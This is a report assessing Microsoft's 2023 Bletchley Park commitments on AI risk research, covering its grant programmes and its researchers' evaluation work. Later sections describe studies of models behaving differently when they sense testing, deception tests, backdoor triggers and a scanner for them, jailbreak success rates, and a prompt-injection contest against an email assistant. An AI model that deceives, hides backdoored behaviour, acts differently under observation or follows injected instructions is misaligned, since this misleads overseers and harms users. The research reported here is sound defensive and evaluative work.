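# Microsoft's 2023 Bletchley commitments on AI risk research, and what it delivered

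## What Microsoft told the UK government about its AI risk research

As it prepared for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the autumn of 2023, the UK government asked the leading AI developers to set out their safety policies in writing. The summit was an international meeting on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Microsoft developed its own AI models and, since 2019, had also worked with OpenAI, whose frontier models it hosted, sold and built into its products.

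Microsoft (2023) prepared a 24-page response for the summit, *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (the "Bletchley policies"). One of its nine sections, "Prioritizing Research on Risks Posed by AI", takes up less than two pages and describes Microsoft's research priorities, its grants to academics and its work with outside bodies.

### The request

The nine headings came from the government. As the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023) gives them, they are:

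- responsible capability scaling (managing risk as models grow stronger)
- model evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail)
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- prevention and monitoring of misuse
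- controls and audits of the data that goes into models

Six companies answered the UK government's request to publish their AI safety policies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. According to the government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the Technology Secretary made the request in September and the companies published on Friday 27 October. But AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, dates the text by Microsoft (2023) to 26 October, and Anthropic explained in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) that it had sent its answers in a letter of 5 October. Inflection, a smaller developer, was added later, so the government's page now lists seven companies.

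On the same Friday, the government published a companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which gave the government's own account of good practice under each heading. The paper was a non-binding reference. Under research on risks, it listed four practices. Companies should do research that advances AI safety, and build tools to defend people against harms from their own systems. They should work with outside researchers to study AI's effects on society, such as those on jobs and misinformation. They should also publish their findings unless publication might itself do harm.

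The government named ten topics for safety research: interpretability (understanding the inner workings of a model), evaluation, robustness against attack, alignment (getting a system to do reliably what its designers intend), bias, privacy, hallucinations, cybersecurity, criminal use and other societal harms. It said companies should not deny researchers access because of "previous or expected criticism", and that it might be important to delay a release until defensive tools are ready. The government reasoned that developers hold the computing power, data and know-how, so outsiders can do little without their help.

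The paper came out on the same day as the answers, so a gap between the two does not prove that a company avoided a question. The paper is still the best guide to what the government meant by the heading.

### The research section, item by item

Microsoft's opening sentence is already wider than the heading above it. The company was investing, Microsoft wrote, in efforts to accelerate research on AI safety, security and societal impact, and also to increase access to AI resources. It then gave five priorities for Microsoft Research, its research division:

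1. Understanding general AI, with ideas drawn from human intelligence and from nature.
2. Developing new models, with the aim of "more capable and aligned forms of AI".
3. Making AI trustworthy, so that society gains from it.
4. Transforming scientific discovery, partly through AI4Science, an organisation that Microsoft had recently set up.
5. Extending human capabilities, with new applications in industries such as agriculture and healthcare.

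After the priorities, Microsoft described Accelerate Foundation Models Research (AFMR), a grant programme. It gives academics access, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, to foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Microsoft had just selected 125 new projects. In the programme's first open call, it had sought work on aligning AI with human goals, beneficial applications, and discovery in the natural and life sciences.

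Microsoft also listed one outside collaboration for each month from July to October. It launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with three other AI companies. Its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, took part in the AI Village at DEF CON, a hacker conference. With OpenAI, it released a study of how text-to-image models fail. It also contributed to the Partnership on AI's draft guidance on deploying foundation models safely. The Partnership brings together companies and civil society groups.

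The last item is public computing. In May, Microsoft had argued for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US scheme to give academics computing power, and for opening it to universities in allied countries.

These statements differ a good deal in how far they bind the company.

| Kind of statement | What Microsoft wrote | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of work already done | It selected the AFMR projects, co-founded the Forum, went to DEF CON, released the image-model study and contributed to the deployment guidance | Nothing more; the work lay in the past |
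| Continuing intent | It invests in the five priorities, is widening its network of collaborators, will deepen its research and supports public computing | Later activity of the same sort and, where Microsoft spoke of expanding, more of it |
| Offer | It would help to write governance practices for academics who study highly capable models | A group forms and Microsoft works in it |

The first row contains most of the specific detail, and very little of the text describes future work. Microsoft looked ahead most clearly when it said it would "continue to expand" the depth of its research, giving AI evaluation and measurement as examples. These are ways of finding out what a model can do and how often it goes wrong. Evaluation is one of the government's ten listed topics, so this is a promise about risk research in the ordinary sense. Microsoft was less firm in offering help, saying it "would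 also welcome the opportunity to help develop such practices".

The section gives no budget, headcount, share of computing power or deadline. Its only figures are the numbers of AFMR projects, institutions and countries. The commitments are so vague that Microsoft could hardly break them, and it would also struggle to prove that it had kept them.

### The July promises behind it

Microsoft presented the Bletchley policies as an update on promises it had made three months earlier. On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company endorsed all the commitments and was adding several of its own, including support for a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

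The full list, *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* (Microsoft, 2023), is dated 19 July and has fourteen items. The grant programme appears in the Bletchley policies because of item 11. In it, Microsoft promised to "increase investment in its academic research programs" so that outside researchers could "undertake research and validate findings" using its foundation models and the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft also promised to design the programme for a diverse community of academics, including those at Minority Serving Institutions in the United States.

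In item 12, Microsoft promised to work with the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, to explore taking part in the NAIRR pilot, including by making independent academic research on AI safety easier. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), published in January, pledged $20 million in Azure credits to the pilot. In item 13, Microsoft promised a yearly transparency report. The first, its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), came out in May 2024.

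Microsoft's July wording was firmer than its October wording. In July it promised to "increase investment", though it gave no starting figure to measure the increase from, whereas in October it mostly described grants it had already made. Its offer on governance practices barely changed. In July Microsoft said it would welcome the chance "to commit to supporting and collaborating with a multistakeholder group" on them, and in October it again welcomed the chance but named no such group.

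### How much of it was research on risk

Microsoft's five priorities only loosely match the government's ten topics. One mentions alignment, but in the same phrase as "more capable". Trustworthy AI could include bias, privacy and reliability. "Understanding general AI" might mean interpretability and evaluation, or the basic science of intelligence, and the text doesn't make clear which. The other two, scientific discovery and applications in farming and medicine, are uses of AI, and a laboratory could do both well while learning almost nothing about how its systems fail. A reasonable criticism is that the government asked about risk and Microsoft replied with its general research agenda, including work on capabilities.

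The complaint is stronger because the companies made two separate commitments in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). One was to prioritise research on societal risks, such as bias and threats to privacy, and the other was to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. In *Progress with our AI commitments*, the blog post that accompanied the Bletchley policies, Microsoft counted its AFMR grants towards the first commitment, including those for beneficial applications and natural science. It also counted towards it a contribution to the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's members support, but gave no amount.

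There is a case for the breadth of Microsoft's list, though the company never argued it at length. Capability and safety overlap, because a model that follows its designers' intentions more consistently is both more useful and less dangerous, and the government's definition of alignment is about this kind of consistency. Benefits were also part of the official brief. UK Government officials made innovation central to the emerging safety practices, and Microsoft had said in July that codes of conduct would help it to "better unlock AI's positive impact". Other headings of the Bletchley policies also cover some of the company's risk work, including its red teaming, its measurements of whether a chatbot's answers match their sources, and its research on fingerprinting AI-generated images.

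Microsoft also asked the government to read its answers together with OpenAI's. This is of limited help because the request concerned how the companies develop and deploy OpenAI's models, not who studies the risks.

All this makes a broad agenda reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving out how the effort was divided. Without that information, readers couldn't tell whether risk was a large or small part of Microsoft's research.

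### What outside readers made of it

Two groups published assessments within days. One was *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It compared the six companies' answers with the 42 practices in the government's paper. Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for possibly meeting it and 0 for failing to meet it, and at least two people independently assigned and checked each score. Microsoft got 75%, a C on the review's scale, level with Google DeepMind and one percentage point ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic had the highest score, 82%, while Amazon got 58% and Meta 48%.

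The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent. They deducted the most points for responsible capability scaling, where Microsoft had only referred to a policy that OpenAI had not finished writing.

The 75% averages over all nine areas, so it means little for the research section. Every company met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and even Meta, last overall, received good scores under the research heading. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had written the practice too broadly. They were surely right, because a practice that every company meets cannot distinguish a serious programme of risk research from a page of general description.

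The other assessment came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares and Matthew Gray both ranked Microsoft fourth of the six companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Soares thought none of the policies were adequate. He also disliked the research heading and would have preferred the government to ask about "prioritizing technical AI alignment research". Under that narrower heading, Microsoft would have been able to list only part of one priority and one strand of its grants.

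Gray described Microsoft as "along for the ride with OpenAI" and concerned mainly with short-term security. He overstated his case when he wrote that Microsoft never brings up biological risks. Microsoft did promise that outside red teams would look for dangerous capabilities, including in biosecurity, in any new, highly capable foundation models it trained, though only in a single sentence outside the research section.

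OpenAI's answer on research was much more definite than Microsoft's. OpenAI (2023) described a new team, Superalignment, with the goal of solving within four years the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and planned to give it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023. It also announced a second team, Preparedness, to track severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and gave a figure of $1 million for a cybersecurity grant programme. Gray found the four-year plan "wildly unrealistic" but gave OpenAI credit for making a prediction that could turn out false. Anthropic's answer was less definite and closer to Microsoft's. Its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a single paragraph, mentioned a scheme that had given selected safety researchers access to the company's model Claude since 2022, and named six internal teams, but gave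 no budget or deadline. Unlike Microsoft's two pages, however, that paragraph was entirely about risk.

### Four tests

Gray also said of these documents that, unless a company refuses the question or answers it badly, "there isn't actually much to evaluate", and that a real judgement would need the companies' track records. By late 2026 Microsoft had a three-year track record. The first two tests of it come from Microsoft's own wording. Activities it said it would "continue" must have carried on, and those it said it would "expand" or, in July, "increase" must have grown, by a measure that stays the same from year to year. Neither test addresses the complaint about breadth, so a third is how much of the work concerned risk, with the government's ten topics as a rough guide. Microsoft set no numerical targets, so the last test is whether an outsider can check any of this from published papers,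 named grants or other people's records.

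## Grants and model access for academics

The grant programme, AFMR, is the easiest part of the research section to follow up, because Microsoft published figures for it and described many of its projects. Microsoft had promised in July 2023 to enlarge the programme.

### From a pilot to an open call

Microsoft Research launched AFMR in April 2023, according to *AI ‘for all’*, a feature on Microsoft's news site, so the scheme already existed when the company made its July promise. In *Accelerate Foundation Models Research*, the Microsoft Research post that introduced the programme, senior director Evelyne Viegas recalled that ChatGPT excited her at first, but she then began to worry about "a potential lack of access to this resource outside of industry". Once Azure offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a Microsoft Research team ran a pilot that gave a small number of academics access to them.

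Risk was not the pilot's main subject. Its topics followed the five priorities that Microsoft later listed in the Bletchley policies. The four projects that Microsoft Research chose to describe were all applications: a chatbot for Korean students writing essays in English, a tool to summarise radiology reports, traffic monitoring from drone footage, and a chat application for astronomy papers.

The first open call followed in autumn 2023. Academics submitted proposals, and Microsoft gave the winners Azure credits, which are prepaid use of its cloud, to spend on the models it hosts. The most detailed terms come from a separate call for Minority Serving Institutions, US colleges that serve large numbers of minority students. Microsoft (2024) asked these applicants for two pages by 30 November 2023. Each winner would get $20,000 in credits and $50,000 in unrestricted funding, do the research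 between January and June 2024, and later present it at the company's headquarters.

Other grants may have carried credits alone. The University of Illinois Chicago announced one in *Mohan Zalake receives support from Microsoft Accelerating Foundation Model Research (AFMR) initiative*. Zalake received access to the models and $20,000 in credits. He was studying how patients react to "digital twins" of their doctors, AI characters with a real doctor's face and voice.

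Credits let researchers send prompts to GPT-4 and study the answers, but not inspect the model's weights. Some applicants expected this limit. A team at Kean University wanted to examine the models' attention mechanisms "if accessible", and one at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence hoped to use internal states "if available". Interpretability was among the UK government's ten topics, and much of that research requires access to a model's internals. Researchers could do that work on models with public weights, such as Llama, and several AFMR teams planned to use such models alongside OpenAI's.

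Microsoft Research set three goals for the programme:

1. Align AI with shared human goals, values and preferences. This covers safety, robustness and transparency, along with new methods of evaluation.
2. Improve human interactions through research on AI in society, with creativity, productivity and unequal access among the themes.
3. Accelerate discovery in the natural sciences.

Only the first goal is about alignment and safety. The second mentions the risk that AI will fail to benefit people, but it is mostly about making AI useful.

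### What the figures measure

Microsoft reported the programme's size several times, and never in quite the same units.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Close to 400 proposals from 170 universities in 33 countries | Demand |
| October 2023 | 125 new projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries | Activity |
| By 9 May 2024 | 200 projects in 15 countries | Activity |
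| 2025 | 123 institutions in 19 countries | Activity |
| 2025 | Over 300 papers | Results, loosely |

The first row comes from the launch post, the second from the Bletchley policies, the third from the news feature, and the last two from Microsoft's 2025 transparency report.

If all 125 projects came from the open call, roughly one in three proposals succeeded. Applicants came from 33 countries, but winners came from only 13.

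The programme then grew from 75 institutions to 123 and from 13 countries to 19. An outsider can partly check this, because the programme's main page, Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* (2023), lists about 120 partners, including one Texas medical centre twice. But Microsoft had promised to increase investment, and the number of institutions doesn't show how much it spent. If that number is cumulative, it would keep rising even in a year when Microsoft spent less.

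Papers are the only measure of results here, and Microsoft Research linked them to grants loosely. It lists a 2021 paper, which predates AFMR, under a Georgia Institute of Technology project on extracting data from tables, and a study of bias in medical software under an MIT project on compressing models. A Duke University paper on prompt injection dates from October 2023, the month Microsoft announced the 125 projects, so a grant from that round is very unlikely to have funded it. If Microsoft drew its total of 300 papers from lists like these, the figure overstates what the grants produced.

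### How many projects were about risk

Microsoft has not published a breakdown of the grants. Its 2024 annual report, quoted in Microsoft Research's *News & features*, gives a single total of "hundreds of projects" for safety and alignment, scientific discovery and beneficial applications. The project descriptions allow a better estimate. Microsoft Research sorted the projects into nine focus areas, and the table below covers six of them. The table's sources include Microsoft Research's *AFMR* (2024) lists for benchmarks and model advancement, and its *Cognition and Societal Benefits*.

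The narrow count includes projects clearly about safety, security, misuse or human oversight of AI. The broad count adds work on bias, hallucination, overconfidence and alignment with people's differing values.

| Focus area | Projects listed | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| Benchmarks, Evaluation and Measurement | 39 | 9 | 18 |
| Model Advancement | 42 | 4 | 11 |
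| Cognition and Societal Benefits | 60 | 1 | 6 |
| Domain Applications | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Scientific Discovery and Innovation | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 183 | 20 | 44 |

About 11% of the listed projects were about risk in the narrow sense and 24% in the broad sense. These are judgements from short descriptions, and another reader could easily move half a dozen projects either way. At least one project, on materials science, appears in two areas. The other three areas are Multimodal and Crossmodal Learning, Creativity and Design, and Multicultural Analysis and Empowerment. Judging by their subjects, including them would probably lower the narrow share, though the multicultural projects might add some work on bias to the broad share.

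The headings don't reliably describe the projects listed under them. Under Responsible AI, Microsoft Research included a chatbot to help students use environmental data and a toolkit for inspecting how wireless networks allocate capacity. It listed a University of Illinois project on teams of AI "scientists" under scientific discovery, but two of the project's four listed papers are about jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

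Even on the broad count, about three-quarters of the projects were about something else. That fits the programme's own goals, and Microsoft didn't hide it. But most of the programme doesn't belong under the White House commitment on societal risks, where Microsoft had counted it.

### Some of the research

The Duke project, led by Neil Gong, is close to what the UK government had asked for. It concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads so that the system follows them. Gong's team found that nobody had systematically studied how well language models withstand it. They planned to define the attack formally, test a range of models and tasks against it, and use the results to design better defences. At Lehigh University, Lichao Sun's group proposed TrustLLM, a benchmark with a public leaderboard and eight dimensions, including truthfulness, safety,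 privacy and fairness.

Before sharing medical notes for research, hospitals use software to remove patients' names. An MIT group led by Marzyeh Ghassemi tested whether nine of these de-identification tools worked equally well on different names. The group made 16 sets of names that varied by gender, race, popularity and decade of popularity, and inserted them into 100 clinical templates. Most of the tools performed significantly better on some groups of names than on others along a majority of these four dimensions, so some patients would be easier to identify. The result is solid and useful, but AFMR can take only limited credit for it because the paper appeared in May 2023, a month after the programme began.

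Tal Linzen's project at New York University tested whether a language model that has learned a task from a few examples in its prompt can still do it when new cases differ from those examples. The team used grammar tests, which can show whether a model relies on sentence structure or on surface clues such as word position. Models trained on computer code did better than models more than ten times their size. The researchers concluded that training on code may make this kind of learning more robust.

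Some of the evaluation work measured what models can do and had little to do with harm. It counts towards Microsoft's promise of deeper work on evaluation but adds little to the understanding of risk. For example, Adrian Weller's group at the University of Cambridge tested whether language models have an intuitive grasp of how real-world quantities vary. The models could beat commonly used machine-learning methods when data was scarce or background knowledge mattered, though the group also found several drawbacks.

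A University of Michigan project that Microsoft Research lists under domain applications is even further from risk research. Venkat Viswanathan's team proposed to test language models on a custom dataset of battery electrolytes, then build the models into an automated system for designing new electrolytes. The project could fully succeed without anyone learning how to make a language model safer.

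### What the grants were worth

Microsoft has given no total for AFMR, but if each of the 125 projects announced in October 2023 received at most $20,000 in credits, that round was worth no more than $2.5 million.

The $20,000 figure is the weak point of this estimate. It comes from one documented grant and the call for Minority Serving Institutions, and Microsoft may have given some teams more. A Cornell University team studying how models represent Indian culture requested $30,000. If every project received that much, the ceiling would be $3.75 million. Grants to Minority Serving Institutions cost more because they include a $50,000 award. Their deadline fell after Microsoft had announced the 125 projects, so they are probably not included in that number. Ten of them would add $700,000, most of it in cash. The calculation also leaves out staff time and later rounds. However, it values credits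 at the price Microsoft charges customers, and providing the service presumably costs Microsoft less.

Even with generous assumptions, the autumn round comes to a few million dollars, compared with the $20 million in credits Microsoft pledged to the NAIRR pilot. A $20,000 grant pays for many queries to a trained model, which is what most of these projects needed, but would cover little of the cost of training a large one.

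### The end of AFMR and what followed

One version of the AFMR page, which Microsoft Research last edited in December 2025, still invited enquiries about a "potential expansion of this initiative" and pointed readers to a newer programme, Agentic AI Research and Innovation (AARI). A Microsoft Research page from July 2026 has no closure notice. By September 2026, Microsoft Research had added a notice that AFMR "has reached its conclusion" and that the pages remain for reference. It therefore probably did so in the summer of 2026, although Microsoft may have stopped making grants some time before.

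Microsoft launched AARI in 2025 to study AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Its goals are valuable applications, the foundations of how agents work, and safety and responsibility. Microsoft Research lists twelve projects, each of which pairs an academic with a named Microsoft researcher. Judging by their titles, five are mainly about safety, risk or security:

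- an early-warning system for unpredictable agents (Universitat Politècnica de València)
- verifiers meant to make reasoning models provably safe (Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur)
- safety that takes account of users' cultures (Singapore University of Technology and Design)
- the risks that emerge when several agents work together (Stanford)
- the "psychological security" of agents (Cornell)

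The other seven include robots, supply chains and visual memory.

Microsoft Research calls AARI "a natural evolution of the foundation AFMR laid". This is partly true. Ten of the twelve universities were AFMR partners, and at least two of the project leaders had AFMR grants. Somak Aditya in Kharagpur went from studying jailbreaks to building the safety verifiers, and Diyi Yang at Stanford went from working on new ways to test models to studying the risks of groups of agents. AARI also has a larger share of projects about risk, at five in twelve compared with roughly one in nine for AFMR by the narrow count.

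The number of projects, however, fell from at least 200 under AFMR to twelve under AARI, and the number on risk fell from about 20 to five. A joint project with a Microsoft researcher may well allow deeper work than a batch of credits, but Microsoft has published neither the size nor the length of the AARI awards, so any gain in depth is unconfirmed. AARI also reaches fewer kinds of institution. AFMR's partners included historically Black colleges and universities such as Fisk, Morehouse and Alabama A&M, in line with the July promise to include Minority Serving Institutions, but none of AARI's twelve universities is historically Black.

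"Natural evolution" is a fair description of the research agenda but not of the grant programme. AFMR's main purpose was to give many academics access to models they couldn't otherwise use, and AARI does not replace that access.

AARI is closer in form to Microsoft Research's AI and Society Fellows programme, which brought 24 fellows into 13 collaborations. One of the 2024 fellows, Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed of the University of Toronto, joined a project on how well image-generating models serve artists and designers in Bangladesh. The programme was small, but it addressed more directly than most AFMR grants the government's request that companies work with outsiders on AI's effects on society.

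### Do the grants make academics dependent?

A company that lends researchers its models gains some influence over their work. It chooses the projects, and it can change or withdraw a model halfway through a study, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. Researchers who hope for another grant may also be less critical of the company's products. Some of the AFMR projects were tied closely to Microsoft from the start. For example, the description of a University of California, Los Angeles project on reasoning mentions its "dependency on Microsoft Azure services".

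Microsoft's answer, which Viegas gave at the outset, is that academics would have had no good way to study the leading models without such a programme. On Microsoft's podcast *Ideas* (2025), she and faculty members from two Minority Serving Institutions described how the grants had helped. Recipients were unlikely to criticise the grants on the company's own podcast, but Microsoft's basic point is sound. In 2023 the most capable models were available only through companies, and universities could not have built their own.

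The projects also don't suggest that Microsoft avoided awkward subjects. It supported Aditya's work on jailbreaks, and the Kean University team looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's own Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The UK government had warned companies not to refuse access because they expected criticism, and on this evidence Microsoft did not refuse it for that reason. However, the project lists don't show which proposals Microsoft turned down, or why.

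The access argument is a good reason to have started AFMR and also a reason not to close it without a replacement. Researchers who designed their studies around free credits now have to pay for the models, apply to a public computing scheme, or switch to models they can run themselves.

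## What Microsoft's own researchers produced

Microsoft kept its promise to deepen its research on AI evaluation and measurement. From 2024 onwards, its researchers published a connected series of papers on how to measure what AI systems do, and several of them criticise methods widely used in the industry. Much of this work comes from the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a group within Microsoft Research.

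### From a vague worry to a score

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot produces harmful stereotypes. People disagree about what a stereotype is, and nobody can observe harmfulness directly. Social scientists have long had the same trouble with ideology and democracy. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, proposed borrowing their methods, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, worked the idea out in full. Their framework adapts one that Adcock and Collier published in 2001, and it has four levels:

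1. The background concept is everything people might mean by the term.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer can see or count.
3. The instruments are the means of counting, such as guidelines for human annotators, a classifier or a scoring rule.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

Their worked example is text that demeans social groups, a harm closely related to stereotyping. The researchers first choose the groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then search fields such as social psychology and linguistics for patterns that mark demeaning text, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. An answer's score is the total number of times these patterns appear in it. An answer that likened older people to an animal twice and to a disease once would score 3.

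To turn this definition into an instrument, the researchers must decide who does the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know the insults from experience, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest but may need more training. The researchers give the annotators guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run a pilot study to see where the annotators disagree. They then decide which chatbot answers the score should describe, draw a sample and add up the counts.

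Wallach and colleagues want several checks on whether the scores are valid before anyone relies on them. Members of the groups might notice that the list leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". If the scores closely match those from a test of general hostility, the instrument may be measuring rudeness instead. A company that used the scores to suppress text might also block useful answers to disabled people who want help writing about their own lives.

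The main benefit is that people, including non-engineers, can debate the definition separately from the instrument. Wallach and colleagues contrast this with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks whose designers went almost straight from a broad definition to crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

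The paper offers an argument but no experiment showing that evaluations built this way predict real harm any better. The framework also can't be used to determine which definition is right. The paper's example uses simple addition, which treats likening people to an object as exactly as bad as likening them to a disease. But readers can at least see that choice and object to it.

### What is wrong with the usual scores

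Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge, frequently another AI model, counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates often can't support the claims people make with them, such as that one system is safer than another.

One problem with comparing jailbreaking methods is that more tries raise the success rate. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each harmful request, while the older one had a single final answer. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also put harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times each without any jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.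 The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The "harmful" requests also included some harmless ones, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

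Then there are the judge's own mistakes. If attacks truly succeed at a rate α, the reported rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge correctly labels 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but correctly labels 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on the second. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

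Developers usually choose an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with human ratings, as if every item had one right answer, but many items have several defensible ones. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found that the judge selected by common methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for more than one right answer.

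Chouldechova and colleagues don't conclude that red teaming is useless, since a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. They took their cases from well-known studies rather than a systematic sample, so they show that prominent work has these faults but not how common the faults are.

### ASSERT

In June 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source tool that builds on the framework. The user describes a behaviour in plain language, and a language model drafts a detailed definition and scoring rules for the user to check and edit. ASSERT then generates test cases, runs them against a system, passes the conversations to an AI judge and reports the share that complied with the rules. It records every choice in a written specification, so another team can repeat the test or change one part of it.

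In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) used the tool to test for deception in conversation. They combined six kinds of deceptive behaviour with four situations, such as a user starting from a false premise, and generated five cases for each combination. Each of the 120 cases was a six-turn conversation with an AI playing the user. They tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and used the same models as judges. The table gives the percentage of conversations each judge passed.

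| System tested | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Opus 4.7 | Judge: Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 82 | 80 | 95 |
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 64 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 50 | 67 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus each come first when they are the judge. Repeat runs with the same settings gave 82% to 87% for GPT-5.5, so chance doesn't explain gaps this large. The two judges' totals for GPT-5.5's conversations were only two points apart, but their verdicts differed on 26 of the 120.

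The scoring rule is also strict, because a conversation fails if it breaks any one of up to ten criteria. If a judge wrongly marked 2% of criteria as broken, and ten criteria applied independently, it would fail 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, of honest conversations. GPT-5.5 failed the same share of conversations in the main test. A small error rate could therefore account for all of its failures, but they may well be genuine, since real errors are probably not independent and not every criterion applies each time.

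Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes ASSERT as helping to produce "valid, executable evaluations". Fogliato and colleagues are more careful, writing that openness about measurement choices is necessary but "not sufficient", and that a score doesn't support conclusions about real users without a further argument linking the test to them. The researchers' account is more credible, because ASSERT exposes an evaluation's weaknesses but leaves people to fix them.

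### Hidden behaviour and hidden instructions

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model notices that it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), named after people's tendency to behave differently when observed, examines this awareness in three models built on Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when a model was aware of a test. They then used the probe to steer the models towards or away from that awareness.

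On a sample of 100 harmful requests, the model QwQ showed awareness of being tested 22.9% of the time. Steering could cut this to zero or raise it to 54.7%. The rates for the other two models also fell to zero, from 13% and 7%. With only 100 requests, a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce a zero, and on another set of prompts one model still showed awareness 6% of the time. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model. In its summary of the wider finding, Microsoft says models were more likely to comply with harmful requests framed as hypothetical or free of consequences.

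A backdoor is a more deliberate kind of hidden behaviour, in which someone trains a model to behave normally until a secret trigger phrase appears in its input. In 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for such models, called Trigger in the Haystack. The scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that the model has memorised some of the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner then looks for recurring fragments in that text and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and attention patterns. Users don't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance, or retrain the model.

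*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside review, calls the scanner a significant result but notes several limits. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In a test with backdoors that made models write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models. It has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

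An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates that last weakness. The researchers built a backdoor into a model, triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and let the model generate 512 short texts. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment tested only the scanner's first step, on a trigger defined by tone rather than a fixed phrase, and the researchers were promoting a rival method. A clean scan is therefore some evidence that a model has no fixed trigger phrase, but very little evidence that it has no subtler trigger.

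Microsoft's largest dataset on attacks came from a public prompt-injection contest. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI email assistant protected by defences. Entrants wrote emails that tried to make the assistant send a message its user had not requested. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different prompts. They knew which defences they faced, yet fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded from start to finish.

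After the contest, the organisers reran the defences on the attacks that had made the assistant try to send an email. The table shows the share of these attacks that each defence caught, and the average number of attempts successful teams needed before they first got past that type of defence.

| Defence | Caught, phase 1 | Caught, phase 2 | Attempts needed, phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60% | 43% | 89 |
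| TaskTracker, with the Phi-3 model | 76% | 90% | 159 |
| AI judge | 99% | 97% | 506 |

TaskTracker, also from Microsoft's research, compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text to see whether the model has drifted from its task. Prompt Shields, the text classifier Microsoft uses as a production defence, came last in the comparison. Microsoft's decision to publish that result suggests it wanted more than good publicity.

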